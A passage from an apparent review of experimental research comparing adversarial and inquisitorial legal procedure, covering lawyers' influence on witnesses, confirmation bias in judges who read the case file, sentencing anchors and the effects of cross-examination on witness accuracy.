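Two experiments published in 1980 used a film in this way, but they studied lawyers' contact with witnesses before trial, not questioning by a judge. The witnesses, 52 undergraduates in the first experiment and 51 in the second, watched a film of a fight. Other students then played partisan or neutral lawyers and interviewed one witness each. A week after watching the film, the witnesses testified about the fight.

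Witnesses who had spoken to a partisan lawyer tended to slant their testimony toward that lawyer's client. The slant influenced listeners who knew nothing about the interviews, affecting both their impression of the facts and their view of who was responsible. The lawyer could therefore sway the decision without speaking in court. German lawyers' reluctance to speak to witnesses is meant to prevent this.

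The effect depended on the lawyer's personality. The researchers measured Machiavellianism, a trait involving a willingness to manipulate others, as an indicator of how aggressively the lawyers conducted their interviews. Partisan lawyers who scored low often ended up with testimony that hurt their own client. This bears more directly on unequal advocacy than the 1973 experiment does, because it compares partisans who differ in their ability to shape a witness's account. But the researchers could not assign personalities at random, so some related trait may explain the difference. They thought trained lawyers would probably have a larger effect than students, but that real courts may have safeguards the simulation lacked.

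### A fact that only one side knows

Disputes often depend on a fact that one party knows and would prefer to hide. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker 2000) analyzes an experiment on such disputes that Block and Parker ran with colleagues. Two parties disputed a sum of money before a referee, and the party who deserved to lose knew a fact that would discredit his case. In the adversarial version, the parties developed and presented the facts, and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the whole inquiry, and the parties were only interested witnesses. A referee who both investigates and decides is closer to Damaska's idea of inquisitorial procedure than a silent judge who hears a single presenter.

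If the deserving party knew nothing about the hidden fact, the inquisitorial procedure uncovered it more often and led to more accurate decisions. If he had a clue to its content, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

A likely reason is that a party with no hint that evidence exists does not know to ask about it. A tenant suing over a damp apartment, for example, will not ask about an inspection report if she has no idea the landlord commissioned one, but a judge who questions the landlord broadly may come across it. If she has heard that an inspector visited, she has a lead and more reason than the judge to pursue it. An experienced lawyer, or a rule requiring the landlord to disclose documents, could give her that lead. Such help might both strengthen the weaker side and change which procedure works better.

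In *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, Block and Parker (2004) then looked at the cases in which the hidden fact never came out. Under Shin's model, an adversarial decision-maker should do well here by treating the better-informed party's silence as a sign that the fact hurts that party. The referees did not reason this way, and the inquisitorial referees were more accurate, the opposite of what Shin's model implies. This undermines one of the main theoretical arguments for adversarial procedure between unequally informed parties, at least when the decision-makers have no training in drawing such inferences.

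Adversarial referees were also more inclined to split the money equally. An equal split limits the size of the error when the referee does not know who is right, but it gives half the money to a party who deserved nothing and kept quiet.

However, *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making* found in experiments that people made better decisions when experts competed to persuade them. Theories in which experts can say anything without penalty had predicted that competition would not help.

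### Spending, settlement and taking care

Procedure also affects what people do before trial, including whether they take care to avoid harming others and whether they settle. An experiment published in 2022 tested these effects using Parisi's idea that procedures differ in how much weight the judge's own findings carry. In Lausanne, 234 students played a medical malpractice game using an experimental currency. A doctor first decided whether to pay for extra care, which cost between 20 and 90 and lowered the risk of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. A harmed patient lost 100. In some rounds the doctor and patient could then settle, and otherwise they went to trial.

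At trial, each side chose how much to spend. The higher spender won, except that the side in the right, either a careful doctor or the patient of a careless one, had a head start and could win while spending somewhat less. The head start was 20 in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version, where it represented the judge's greater role in finding evidence. Each side paid its own costs whether it won or lost.

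| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per side, settlement not possible | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Average spending per side after settlement failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Disputes settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Doctors taking care, settlement not possible | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Doctors taking care, settlement possible | 50.2% | 56.8% |

The inquisitorial version reduced spending, but only by half as much as predicted. When the sides could not settle, the theory predicted that each would spend 40 in the adversarial version and 15 in the inquisitorial one, a saving of 25. The actual saving was 12.5, because people spent more than predicted in both versions, especially the inquisitorial one. In the adversarial version, the two sides together spent about 106 to fight over 100.

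Fewer disputes settled in the inquisitorial version. When a trial is cheaper, the two sides have less to gain by avoiding it. The additional trials offset part of the saving. The evidence on care is weaker. Doctors took significantly more care in the inquisitorial version when settlement was impossible, but not when they could settle. The overall difference in care was not significant once the researchers accounted for what care cost each doctor.

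Careful doctors won more often in the inquisitorial version, but this is little evidence of how accurate real judges are. The head start always went to the party in the right, so the simulated judge could never investigate badly or favor the wrong party. Both players also began each round with the same amount of money. The experiment therefore shows how people with equal funds respond to a reliable judge, but not whether such a judge protects a poorer party against a richer one.

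### Which procedure people prefer

Thibaut and Walker also studied whether people regard a procedure as fair. In one experiment, described by Diamond and Zeisel, participants were accused of business espionage. Some had reason to believe they were guilty, some had reason to believe they were innocent, and others did not know. Each went through an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial, which ended in a conviction or an acquittal. Both participants and observers favored the adversarial trial.

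In another study, students in the United States, England, France and Germany chose among several procedures, and all four groups preferred the adversarial one. Diamond and Zeisel were impressed that students from countries with inquisitorial courts shared this preference. Crombag (2003), in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, lists the preference among the program's main claims, along with the claims that adversarial procedure is better at establishing facts and at combating bias. The claim about preference has a firmer basis than the claim about facts, because an experimenter can measure a preference without knowing who was guilty. But Diamond and Zeisel cautioned that college students might be less willing than other people to hand control to an official.

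Later studies examined the reasons for the preference. Latour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, tried people who believed they were innocent under one of four procedures. *Procedural Justice* separates three features of adversarial procedure: there are two lawyers instead of one, the lawyer is on the client's side, and the client chooses the lawyer. Each feature increased participants' satisfaction by about the same amount, while observers cared only that there were two lawyers.

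An active judge did not make the procedure seem less just. People apparently cared more about having their own lawyer than about having a silent judge, so a court that combines active judges with partisan lawyers, as German courts do, may keep much of the perceived fairness.

Thibaut and Walker also asked people to choose a procedure before they knew which side of the dispute they would be on. This followed the philosopher John Rawls's argument that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own position. The participants again preferred adversarial procedure. For unequal advocacy, though, uncertainty about who will have the better lawyer is more relevant. Someone who risks facing a much stronger lawyer might choose differently from someone who is unsure only whether they will sue or defend.

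Despite these results, Thibaut and Walker did not recommend adversarial procedure for every dispute. Sevier (2020) explains in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* that their 1978 article "A Theory of Procedure" distinguished disputes about what is true from disputes about how to divide something. In their theory, inquisitorial procedure gives priority to truth, while adversarial procedure gives priority to justice between the parties.

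In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) found that people regard inquisitorial procedure as more accurate and adversarial procedure as fairer. In a second study, the outcome of the dispute strongly affected how much truth and justice people thought the adversarial system had provided, but not their view of the inquisitorial system. A party who loses to a better lawyer may therefore find adversarial procedure less fair than these averages suggest.

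## Experiments on bias in investigating judges and partisan lawyers

Sevier's participants trusted inquisitorial procedure to find the truth. The main psychological reason to doubt that it does is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and weigh evidence so that it supports what one already believes. Someone who investigates a crime soon suspects someone, and that suspicion influences which evidence she looks for and how she interprets it. If she also decides the case, she has to evaluate a theory she formed herself.

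An investigating judge can be biased without wanting the suspect to be guilty. Many psychologists explain the bias through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Barton (1993), in *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes*, discusses a judge who thinks the defendant is probably guilty and expects the next witness to incriminate him. If the witness clears him instead, the judge can decide that the witness is unreliable, or that the other witnesses' testimony is enough to convict. Either is easier than giving up a belief that many of the judge's other beliefs depend on.

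In an extreme example from Germany, a court in 2005 sentenced a farmer's wife and a daughter's former boyfriend to eight and a half years in prison for killing the farmer, Rudolf Rupp, cutting up his body and feeding it to their animals. Investigators had found no blood at the supposed scene. In 2009 Rupp's car and body turned up in the Danube. The courts at first refused a retrial, reasoning that although he might have died in some other way, the other findings still stood.

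### Judges who read the file before trial

Before a German criminal trial can begin, the court must decide from the investigation file that the defendant is sufficiently likely to be guilty. Bernd Schünemann, a professor of criminal law, thought this made confirmation bias at the trial almost inevitable. He and his colleagues at the University of Mannheim tested the idea in several experiments, which Barton summarizes.

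In one experiment, 45 judges read either an incriminating file or a balanced one and said whether they would open a trial. They then all read the same trial record, which contained mixed evidence. Those who had seen the incriminating file convicted more often and were more confident in their verdicts. German judges are supposed to base the verdict on what they hear at trial, even though an incriminating file contains information about guilt.

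In another experiment, 34 trainee lawyers read a case file and a trial record. For some, the record ended with a surprise defence witness who accused the prosecution's witnesses of lying and plotting against the defendant. His testimony seemed to hurt the defence. Of the 15 participants who read it, 12 convicted (80%), compared with 13 of the other 19 (68%), though two fewer convictions among the 15 would have erased the gap. Those who read the testimony also found the main prosecution witnesses significantly more credible, which is a firmer result.

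The experiment most relevant to the choice of procedure involved 35 judges and prosecutors, who worked through a long trial record on a computer. Some had received the investigation file a few days earlier. Those who had read it convicted significantly more often. They also remembered the testimony of a defence witness who appeared late in the trial less accurately, and attributed statements to him that he had never made.

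*A Teoria da Dissonância Cognitiva e a Imparcialidade do Juiz* (Cabral and Araújo, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which every judge who knew the file convicted, while the others were divided. Participants were more attentive when they could question the witnesses themselves. File readers asked the most questions but remembered less of the testimony, correctly answering about 60% of the questions about it, compared with about 70% for the others. Schünemann, quoted in *O juiz penal e a teoria da dissonância cognitiva*, concluded that judges use their questions to confirm their first hypotheses. But file readers may also ask more simply because the file gives them more to ask about.

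*Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions* (Schünemann and Bandilla, 1989) concluded that the best arrangement is an active judge who has no prior knowledge of the case. Neither German nor American criminal courts work this way. Such a judge would also have to question witnesses unprepared, which is the problem Damaska raised, and if she learned about the case from the lawyers, their skill would matter again. The German civil judge may be a reasonable compromise, because he prepares from both sides' pleadings instead of a police file.

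The Mannheim samples were small. As in the 1972 experiment on prior expectations, the cases were ambiguous and had no correct verdict, so a conviction was not necessarily a mistake. The memory errors are better evidence of harm, because the researchers knew what the witness had said. Barton points out that the witnesses in some of the experiments were prison inmates, and he expects much less bias when there is reliable forensic evidence. He also notes that most members of a German panel, including the lay judges, have not read the file.

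Barton therefore urged defence lawyers to present their side as early as possible, preferably before the trial, although some handbooks advised holding back a witness for a surprise. He cites the trial of a Turkish woman for killing her husband, in which her lawyers asked for an ethnologist's evidence on the 27th day, after the closing speeches. The court heard the ethnologist but took little notice, and the woman received a life sentence. Nobody knows whether an earlier request would have helped. But if Barton is right, a defendant whose judge knows the file needs a lawyer who acts early, and not every defendant can afford one.

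### Newer studies

Later experiments with more participants have produced mixed results. In one published in 2022, 143 German judges and prosecutors read about a serious assault in which the victim's father was the suspect. One witness incriminated him. A second witness either recognized the father's voice or said that the voice had sounded much too young. The circumstances in which this witness heard the voice were identical in both versions. Participants rated these circumstances as significantly poorer when the testimony contradicted the suspicion, but they did not rate the witness as significantly less trustworthy or the statement as significantly less reliable. The effect on ratings of the circumstances accounted for only about 3% of their variation, and a joint test of all three measures found no significant effect.

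A follow-up with 519 students found lower ratings for both the circumstances (4.87 compared with 5.62 on a nine-point scale) and the statement's reliability (6.11 compared with 6.38). Law students were as biased as other students. The researchers expected larger effects in real cases, where police, prosecutors and judges each build on the suspicions of those before them. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

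Rassin (2020), in *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, found a much larger effect on verdicts. He gave 105 Dutch criminal judges a ten-page file about a street assault. In one version, the victim had permanent injuries, and the suspect was a psychopath with four prior offences and an untrustworthy face. In the other, the victim had a mild injury, the suspect was mentally healthy with one childhood offence and a trustworthy face, and the exonerating evidence appeared earlier in the file. None of these differences was legally relevant to guilt, but the first version raised the conviction rate from 32% to 62%.

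Rassin then asked the judges which further inquiries they would order. Judges who had voted to convict chose an average of 0.76 exonerating inquiries, and those who had voted to acquit chose 1.75. Both groups chose about 2.3 incriminating ones. The task resembles that of an investigating judge, who decides what to look for next. Rassin classed a DNA test of the victim's clothes as incriminating, although such a test can also clear a suspect. The judges never saw the results of their inquiries, so nobody knows whether their choices would have changed any verdicts.

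In Sweden, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2018) studied judges who had ordered a defendant's detention. They found some confirmation bias after the decision, but detention did not affect how judges evaluated a new, ambiguous piece of evidence.

Small effects on ratings are compatible with large effects on verdicts, given Damaska's point that even a weak bias can tip a close case.

### Remedies for the investigator's bias

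O'Brien (2009) had people review a mock police file and found that those who named a suspect early went on to favor evidence against that suspect. Asking them why their theory might be wrong reduced the bias, but asking them to name additional suspects did not. Requiring an investigating judge to list alternative scenarios might therefore achieve little unless she also has to argue against her preferred one. Schmittat and Englich (2016) found that responsibility reduced confirmatory thinking among legal experts, which suggests that making a judge responsible for the investigation need not make her more biased.

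European human rights law relies instead on separating the roles of investigator and judge. Pereira (2020), in *Juiz das Garantias*, explains that the European Court of Human Rights considers a judge's impartiality compromised if the judge investigated the case before trying it. A judge who earlier decided to detain the defendant can usually still try the case, unless that decision required a firm view of the defendant's guilt, as in *Hauschildt v Denmark*.

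Pereira doubts that judicial bias justifies reorganizing the criminal courts, as Brazil set out to do with a 2019 law that assigned the investigation and the trial to different judges. He argues that courts must give reasons for their decisions and that appeals can correct mistakes. He adds that if early rulings biased a judge, they would also bias the appeal judges who reviewed them. Separating the roles would also not address Schünemann's main finding, because his participants were influenced by reading someone else's file and had not investigated anything themselves.

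### What a partisan role does to a lawyer

Lawyers are supposed to argue for one side, but they also need to know how strong their case is when they advise a client or negotiate. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) tested whether lawyers can set their role aside. In Bonn, 149 students acted as interns for either the prosecution or the defence in the case of an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. They read the evidence and spent twenty minutes outlining a closing speech. They then predicted how a real German court had decided the case, and earned €5 if they were right.

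Of the students on the prosecution side, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% on the defence side. They made these predictions after their role had ended, when bias could only cost them money. Engel and Glöckner repeated the experiment with 92 students and a one-in-ten chance of winning €100. The gap was similar, at 56% compared with 40%, but only marginally significant.

The students rated each type of evidence before they learned their role and again at the end. The second time, they gave much less weight to evidence against their side but hardly changed their view of evidence for it. Differences in what they chose to reread did not explain the bias. Students who took longer to make the prediction showed no significant bias, perhaps because they corrected themselves, or perhaps because less biased people found the question harder.

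A third experiment, with only 29 students, extended this to plea bargaining. The students knew that an accurate prediction would help their own side, but the prosecution side still demanded significantly higher penalties than the defence side offered. Half of the defence side would not accept any penalty. Biased advocates may therefore go to trial when a settlement would have served their client better.

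Telling people to be fair may not prevent this bias. Engel and Glöckner describe a study by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which people investigated an accusation of cheating on behalf of either a university or the student. The participants favored their own side and hoped it would win, even though they were told to be objective. In the 1973 experiment by Lind and colleagues, by contrast, lawyers who served the court passed on a balanced selection of facts. Being assigned a side may bias people more than being told to win.

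*The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review by Dan Simon, argues that partisan roles distort lawyers' beliefs, motivations and emotions as well as their reading of the evidence. Simon treats this as a serious fault of American procedure. But the prosecutor and the defence lawyer are biased in opposite directions, so their biases may roughly cancel out for a judge who hears both, provided the lawyers are about equally good. Only the defence lawyer has the job of countering an investigating judge's bias, and the judge can refuse that lawyer's requests.

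### Whose expert?

Expert witnesses also tend to favour the side that hires them. Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders using standard risk scales, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The researchers assigned the sides, so the experts' earlier opinions cannot explain the difference. In a real case, a party can also search for a favourable expert, which adds to the bias and benefits whoever can afford to keep looking.

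If the court appoints the expert, as German courts do, the expert has no client to please and neither party can pick an expert who favors its side. The usual objection is that the expert's mistakes may go unnoticed, because judges appoint experts on subjects that the judges themselves do not understand. They are therefore poorly placed to spot a bad method or a minority opinion presented as settled. With two opposing experts, the judge at least learns that the question is disputed.

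The court's suspicion can also influence a neutral expert. Several studies have found that crime scene investigators may interpret the same scene differently depending on what they already know about the case. An expert who reads an incriminating file may reach a conclusion that seems to confirm the police's view independently but partly repeats it. Courts could reduce this risk by giving the expert only the material needed to answer the question.

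The parties can also hire their own experts to criticize the court's expert. This restores the challenge, but only for a party who can pay. The richer side would still have an advantage, though probably a smaller one than if it supplied the court's only expert evidence.

### How advocates still influence an active judge

At the end of a German criminal trial, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer can each propose a sentence. This number can act as an anchor, pulling a later estimate toward it. Earlier studies had found anchoring even among experienced judges, but in many of those studies the number came from an artificial source, such as a journalist's phone call. The studies also usually presented only one number, whereas a real judge hears two.

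In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) gave 475 German law students a detailed manslaughter case in which a man hit his partner's lover over the head with a bottle. All the students read the same evidence, but the researchers varied the two proposed sentences and the order of the closing speeches.

| Prosecution's proposal | Defence's proposal | Average sentence, prosecution speaks first | Average sentence, defence speaks first |
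|---|---|---|---|
| 105 months | 75 months | 89.5 months | 87.9 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 102.9 months | 102.6 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 84.7 months | 85.8 months |

When the prosecutor asked for four more years, the average sentence rose by about 14 months. When the defence lawyer asked for four years less, it fell by about 17 months. The order of the speeches made no difference. An advocate's request can therefore change a sentence by more than a year, even when the facts and the law stay the same. These results measure persuadability directly, although the participants were students passing imaginary sentences.

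The students may not have been irrational, since a legal professional's proposal is some evidence of what sentence is reasonable. But the advocate's choice of number still matters. An inexperienced defence lawyer who asks for 75 months because it seems realistic may do worse for the client than one who asks for 27. Asking for a low sentence requires no extra money, so better training might reduce this inequality more easily than it could reduce a difference in funds for investigation.

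The students also disagreed more when the two proposals were far apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus think some followed the prosecution and others the defence, instead of each averaging the two. Extreme proposals may therefore make a sentence depend more on which judge hears the case.

Other German researchers had argued that the prosecution gains by speaking first. Imhoff and Nickolaus found no such advantage, and experiments on the order of evidence suggest, if anything, the opposite. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, tested 221 and then 332 laypeople on a version of the case about the company safe. The evidence they saw last had more influence. Asking some of them for a provisional view halfway through did not make them cling to it, which counts against the idea that any early opinion will harden. But Schünemann's judges had read a whole file, which may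 be harder to set aside than a tentative opinion.

Results from real judges are weaker. Kuhn, Enescu and colleagues (2008), in *Wird das Gerichtsurteil von der Reihenfolge der angehörten Zeugenaussagen beeinflusst?*, sent all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland a film of a hit-and-run trial, varying the order of its three witnesses. Only 208 replied. An eyewitness for the defence helped the defendant significantly more when he testified later. The position of the prosecution's expert did not matter, and an alibi witness tended to help more when he testified earlier, though this result was not significant. One significant result out of three only weakly supports the researchers' conclusion that the last evidence counts most.

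In Swiss courts, the presiding judge usually decides the order of the evidence, so any advantage from that order depends more on the judge than on the lawyers' skill. Kuhn and colleagues proposed letting the accused choose the order instead, though in practice the defence lawyer would often choose.

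## Cross-examination and the accuracy of witnesses

Common-law lawyers' standard answer to the worry that a party will present slanted testimony is that the opposing lawyer can cross-examine the witness. John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence law, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Several US Supreme Court justices have quoted him, according to *Does Cross-Examination Help Jurors Detect Deception?* (Greathouse, 2009). Wigmore also warned that a lawyer could use cross-examination to "make the truth appear like falsehood". Langbein called Wigmore's praise an article of faith.

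Cross-examination is meant to expose witnesses who lie and correct honest witnesses who are mistaken. It can do either only if it affects true and false testimony differently. If accurate witnesses back down as often as inaccurate ones, a court learns nothing about a witness's accuracy when the witness backs down.

### Witnesses to staged events

*Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews experiments in which children take part in an event and later answer questions modelled on real trial transcripts. In the first, from 2003, Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked what they remembered and put four yes-or-no questions to them. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of the interview, and a questioner tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example,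 the questioner might tell a child who remembered trying on handcuffs that she only said so because someone had told her to.

Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They gave up correct answers as readily as incorrect ones and ended up no more accurate than if they had guessed. This was true even of children whose first answers had all been correct. *The negative effect of cross-examination style questioning on children's accuracy* (Zajac and Hayne, 2006) repeated the experiment with nine- and ten-year-olds. The older children changed fewer answers and were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers.

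The children had mostly given in to the questioning rather than forgotten what happened. In a later experiment, a different adult asked the original questions again a week after the cross-examination, and the children's accuracy returned to its earlier level. Accuracy also fell when an interviewer repeated the original questions, but cross-examination reduced it several times as much, so being questioned twice explains little of the effect.

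Because a script that attacks every answer only crudely imitates a lawyer, Henry, Crane and colleagues (2021) recruited six barristers with between 5 and 21 years of experience in criminal law for *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children*. The barristers questioned 176 children, most of them between eight and eleven years old, about a minor theft the children had seen about 11 months earlier. Each barrister had a statement from the "defendant" containing seven false points and could challenge the child on each point up to four times, in any way. Only ten children resisted all seven false suggestions, even though the sessions averaged less than nine minutes, compared with the hours of questioning that real child witnesses sometimes face.

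Lawyers can also correct witnesses' errors. In one study, experienced trial lawyers cross-examined twelve children aged three to five, some of whom held false beliefs after suggestive interviews. Many of the misled children became accurate under cross-examination. The overall improvement was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real effect.

Adults also change their accounts under cross-examination. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. About four weeks later, they were cross-examined by a trainee barrister who knew that changes to their accounts on four points would help the client. Sixteen (73%) changed their account on at least one point, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26%. Some of the students had earlier discussed the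 video with a partner, not knowing that the partner had seen a slightly different version. These students were less accurate than the others before the cross-examination but not after it, probably because the others' accuracy had fallen more.

Cross-examination can make testimony less accurate even when it changes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. In an online experiment at the University of Warwick, 151 adults saw a picture story about a thief, answered 20 plain questions and faced cross-examination-style questions a few days later. They changed 53% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. But about three-quarters of their first answers had been right, so they changed 724 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 369 wrong ones. At these rates, cross-examination would improve the testimony only of witnesses whose first answers were right less than about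 62% of the time. The cross-examination-style questions were not the only cause of the changes, since a comparison group that answered only plain questions also became less accurate. A lawyer could do better by challenging only doubtful answers, but lawyers have more reason to challenge answers that hurt their client.

### Confusing questions and leading questions

Cross-examiners mostly ask leading questions, which suggest the answer, because an open question lets the witness say something damaging. Their questions are also often hard to follow. One lawyer asked a child, "So neither of your brothers weren't there?"

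Negatives in questions clearly make witnesses less accurate. In one experiment, adults who had watched a video of an assault answered either simple questions or complicated versions such as "Is it not true that the woman did not go into the house?" Those who got the complicated versions were 41% less accurate. In the Warwick experiment, people took 8 seconds to answer a simple question, about 10 seconds to answer one with one negative, and 14 seconds to answer one with two. They were much more accurate when they added an explanation in their own words, which suggests that they often remembered the fact but chose the wrong "yes" or "no".

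Inviting witnesses to say when they are confused may not help enough. When children in another study believed they had understood a question phrased in legal language, they were right only 54% of the time. Questions with several parts probably cause similar trouble, but experimenters have usually tested them together with other difficult kinds of question, so their separate effect is unclear.

The evidence on leading questions is less consistent. They did not reduce accuracy in the Warwick experiment or in a follow-up with 352 adults. One earlier experiment found that they did, and another found that only negatives did. Social pressure may explain the difference. Someone answering on a screen can easily ignore a suggestion, while a witness facing a lawyer has to contradict an authoritative person who keeps returning to the point. In a study where a questioner cross-examined 60 mock witnesses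 about a hit-and-run, the more forceful kind of leading question reduced accuracy the most. If this explanation is right, rewording questions can remove the confusion in cross-examination but not all of the pressure.

### The skill of the questioner

There is little evidence that a more skilled cross-examiner gets different results. In a 1989 experiment that Greathouse describes, experienced and inexperienced lawyers questioned eyewitnesses who had identified either the right person or the wrong one. The lawyers' experience did not affect how guilty jurors thought the defendant was. In one exploratory analysis in the study by Henry and colleagues, the children's resistance varied with the barrister, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the type of help the children had received. Neither result rules out a large advantage for an exceptional advocate,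 or for an average one facing a party without a lawyer.

Skilled cross-examination may also be gentler than people expect. Textbooks for trial lawyers recommend questioning children gently, because a child is more likely to agree with a friendly adult. Confusing questions may even backfire. In 46 child abuse trials, convictions were more common when the defence asked more complex questions. This may be because lawyers resort to such questions when their case is weak, or because jurors sympathize with a child who has to endure them.

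A good lawyer can also prepare the party's own witnesses. Wheatcroft and Ellison's *Evidence in Court* studied 60 mock witnesses, some of whom learned about cross-examination beforehand. According to the University of Liverpool, the informed witnesses gave more accurate testimony. Zajac and her colleagues developed a 20-minute practice session for children, on a topic unrelated to the case. Prepared children abandoned fewer of their correct answers and still corrected as many mistakes as unprepared children did. However, the benefit faded with time, and the prepared children still lost some accuracy. If preparation depends on the parties, witnesses for the side with the worse lawyer are less likely to receive it.

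### Telling honest witnesses from dishonest ones

Cross-examination could still be useful if it showed a court whom to believe. *The Diagnostic Value of Children's Responses to Cross-Examination Questioning* (Zajac, Irvine and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 56 children aged 6 to 11 who had played computer games with a parent. Some children had done the two activities they described, while other parents had coached their child to make them up. Under cross-examination, the lying children moved toward the truth and the truthful children moved away from it to a similar extent, so a child who backed down might have been lying or telling the truth beforehand.

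Greathouse tested 106 adults, only some of whom had seen a man steal a wallet, and gave them reasons either to lie or to tell the truth about it. They then underwent a traditional cross-examination, one based on research into lie detection, or none. Liars behaved differently under the two kinds of cross-examination, but the kind used had no effect on how truthful jurors thought the witnesses were. In another experiment, adults judging whether children were lying did about as well as chance, with 49% accuracy after direct questioning and 52% after cross-examination.

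Results for honest but mistaken witnesses are more mixed. In a 1979 experiment, jurors watched a cross-examination of eyewitnesses to a mock theft.

| Style of cross-examination | Jurors who believed accurate witnesses | Jurors who believed mistaken witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Leading questions | 84% | 73% |
| Non-leading questions | 76% | 86% |

Jurors believed accurate witnesses more often when the questions were leading, and mistaken witnesses more often when the questions were open and less combative. This is some of the best evidence for Wigmore's view, but research assistants rather than lawyers asked the questions. When the same research group used real lawyers in the 1989 experiment, jurors rated the defendant about equally guilty whether the eyewitness was right or wrong.

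Witnesses may also become falsely confident before the trial, for instance when a police officer tells them they have picked out the right person. In *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2023) showed 128 people testimony with or without cross-examination and found that cross-examination did not solve this problem.

Jurors can discount answers that a lawyer has obviously forced. When a child in a mock trial withdrew an allegation of abuse after unsuitable questioning, the conviction rate did not fall significantly, but it did fall when she withdrew it after questions suited to her age. Answers obtained by gentle cross-examination may be harder to discount. All these studies used lay people, and professional judges might do better.

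### What re-examination adds

After cross-examination, the lawyer who called a witness can usually question the witness again to repair any damage. In Fluet and Lanzi's (2026) model, this step appears essential. A plaintiff who has to prove a case may have withheld unfavorable evidence, and the defendant's lawyer asks questions designed to suggest that the plaintiff did, which will make some honest plaintiffs look evasive too.

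Cross-examination can change which cases a court gets wrong without reducing the number. Suppose that without cross-examination a court would rule for 100 plaintiffs, 70 of whom deserve to win. The defence lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail cross-examination, but the court will rule against those who fail only if at least half of them deserve to lose. The lawyer therefore questions them hard enough that 25 undeserving and 25 deserving plaintiffs fail. The court avoids 25 mistakes but makes 25 new ones, so it still gets 30 cases wrong.

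Re-examination limits this tactic. Suppose that 25 of the 50 plaintiffs who failed gave damning answers, and that 20 of those 25 deserve to lose. The other 25 only sounded awkward, and 20 of them deserve to win. If their own lawyers can show that their answers were awkward rather than damning, the court will rule for them, and its mistakes will fall from 30 to 15.

Fluet and Lanzi also find that cross-examination discourages both sides from looking for evidence. The defendant can attack the plaintiff's testimony instead of finding counterevidence, and the plaintiff has less to gain from evidence that cross-examination may discredit. The table gives one of their numerical examples.

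| | No cross-examination | Cross-examination only | With re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff finds the evidence | 86% | 79% | 84% |
| Defendant finds the evidence | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| Honest plaintiff fails questioning | – | 44% | 5% |
| Plaintiff hiding evidence fails questioning | – | 85% | 55% |
| Correct decisions | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

Re-examination does not always make up for the lost evidence. In a second example, where it is easier to make a plaintiff look evasive, the court decides correctly in 71.7% of cases with cross-examination alone and in 76.0% when re-examination follows. Even the higher rate is slightly below the rate with no questioning.

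In the model, the two lawyers can ask equally revealing questions. A plaintiff who has no lawyer, or whose lawyer is too weak to repair the damage done by cross-examination, would get results closer to those in the middle column. A judge who did the questioning would produce the same results as cross-examination followed by re-examination, regardless of the lawyers' skill. But she would have to know enough to ask questions as revealing as those of the lawyers in the model.

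### Other ways to test a witness

Judges in adversarial courts can already stop unsuitable questions, but they seldom do. In one survey, over 87% of judges said they monitored the questions asked of children and made sure the children could understand them. Yet researchers who read 26 New Zealand trial transcripts found that nobody had intervened to protect a child from an unsuitable question. Judges may fear seeming biased. A judge who asks the questions herself, as in Germany, does not have to interrupt anyone. The experiments on witnesses did not test such a judge, but accuracy fell less when an interviewer only repeated neutral questions, which suggests that she would do less harm to accurate testimony.

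England and Wales have kept cross-examination by lawyers but provide intermediaries, trained professionals who help vulnerable witnesses and the court understand each other. Intermediaries are impartial and may object to the form of a question but not its subject. In the experiment by Henry and colleagues, 33 of the children had intermediaries, who assessed each child, reviewed the barristers' questions beforehand and interrupted when necessary.

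When children had an intermediary at cross-examination, statements with a tag such as "didn't he?" made up 4% of what the barristers said to them, compared with between 19% and 28% for the other groups. These children also resisted false suggestions better, scoring 0.63 points higher than a comparison group on a scale from 0 (agreeing at once) to 2 (never agreeing), after adjustment for age, IQ and memory. They had also had an intermediary at their first interview, so the help at cross-examination may not explain all of the difference. Intermediaries are attractive as a response to unequal advocacy because they restrain a forceful lawyer without the other side needing an equally good one.

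Courts in England and Wales can also record the cross-examination before the trial. They began testing this in 2014 and have since extended it to every Crown Court, the courts that try serious crimes. The judge first holds a hearing at which she can limit the questioning. Researchers found fewer suggestive questions and simpler language in cases with such a hearing than in cases without one. Recording early also shortens the witness's wait to be cross-examined. This probably helps somewhat, since two of the three experiments that varied the delay found lower accuracy after a longer one. But children did badly even when questioned within days, so the limits on questions may matter more than the recording.

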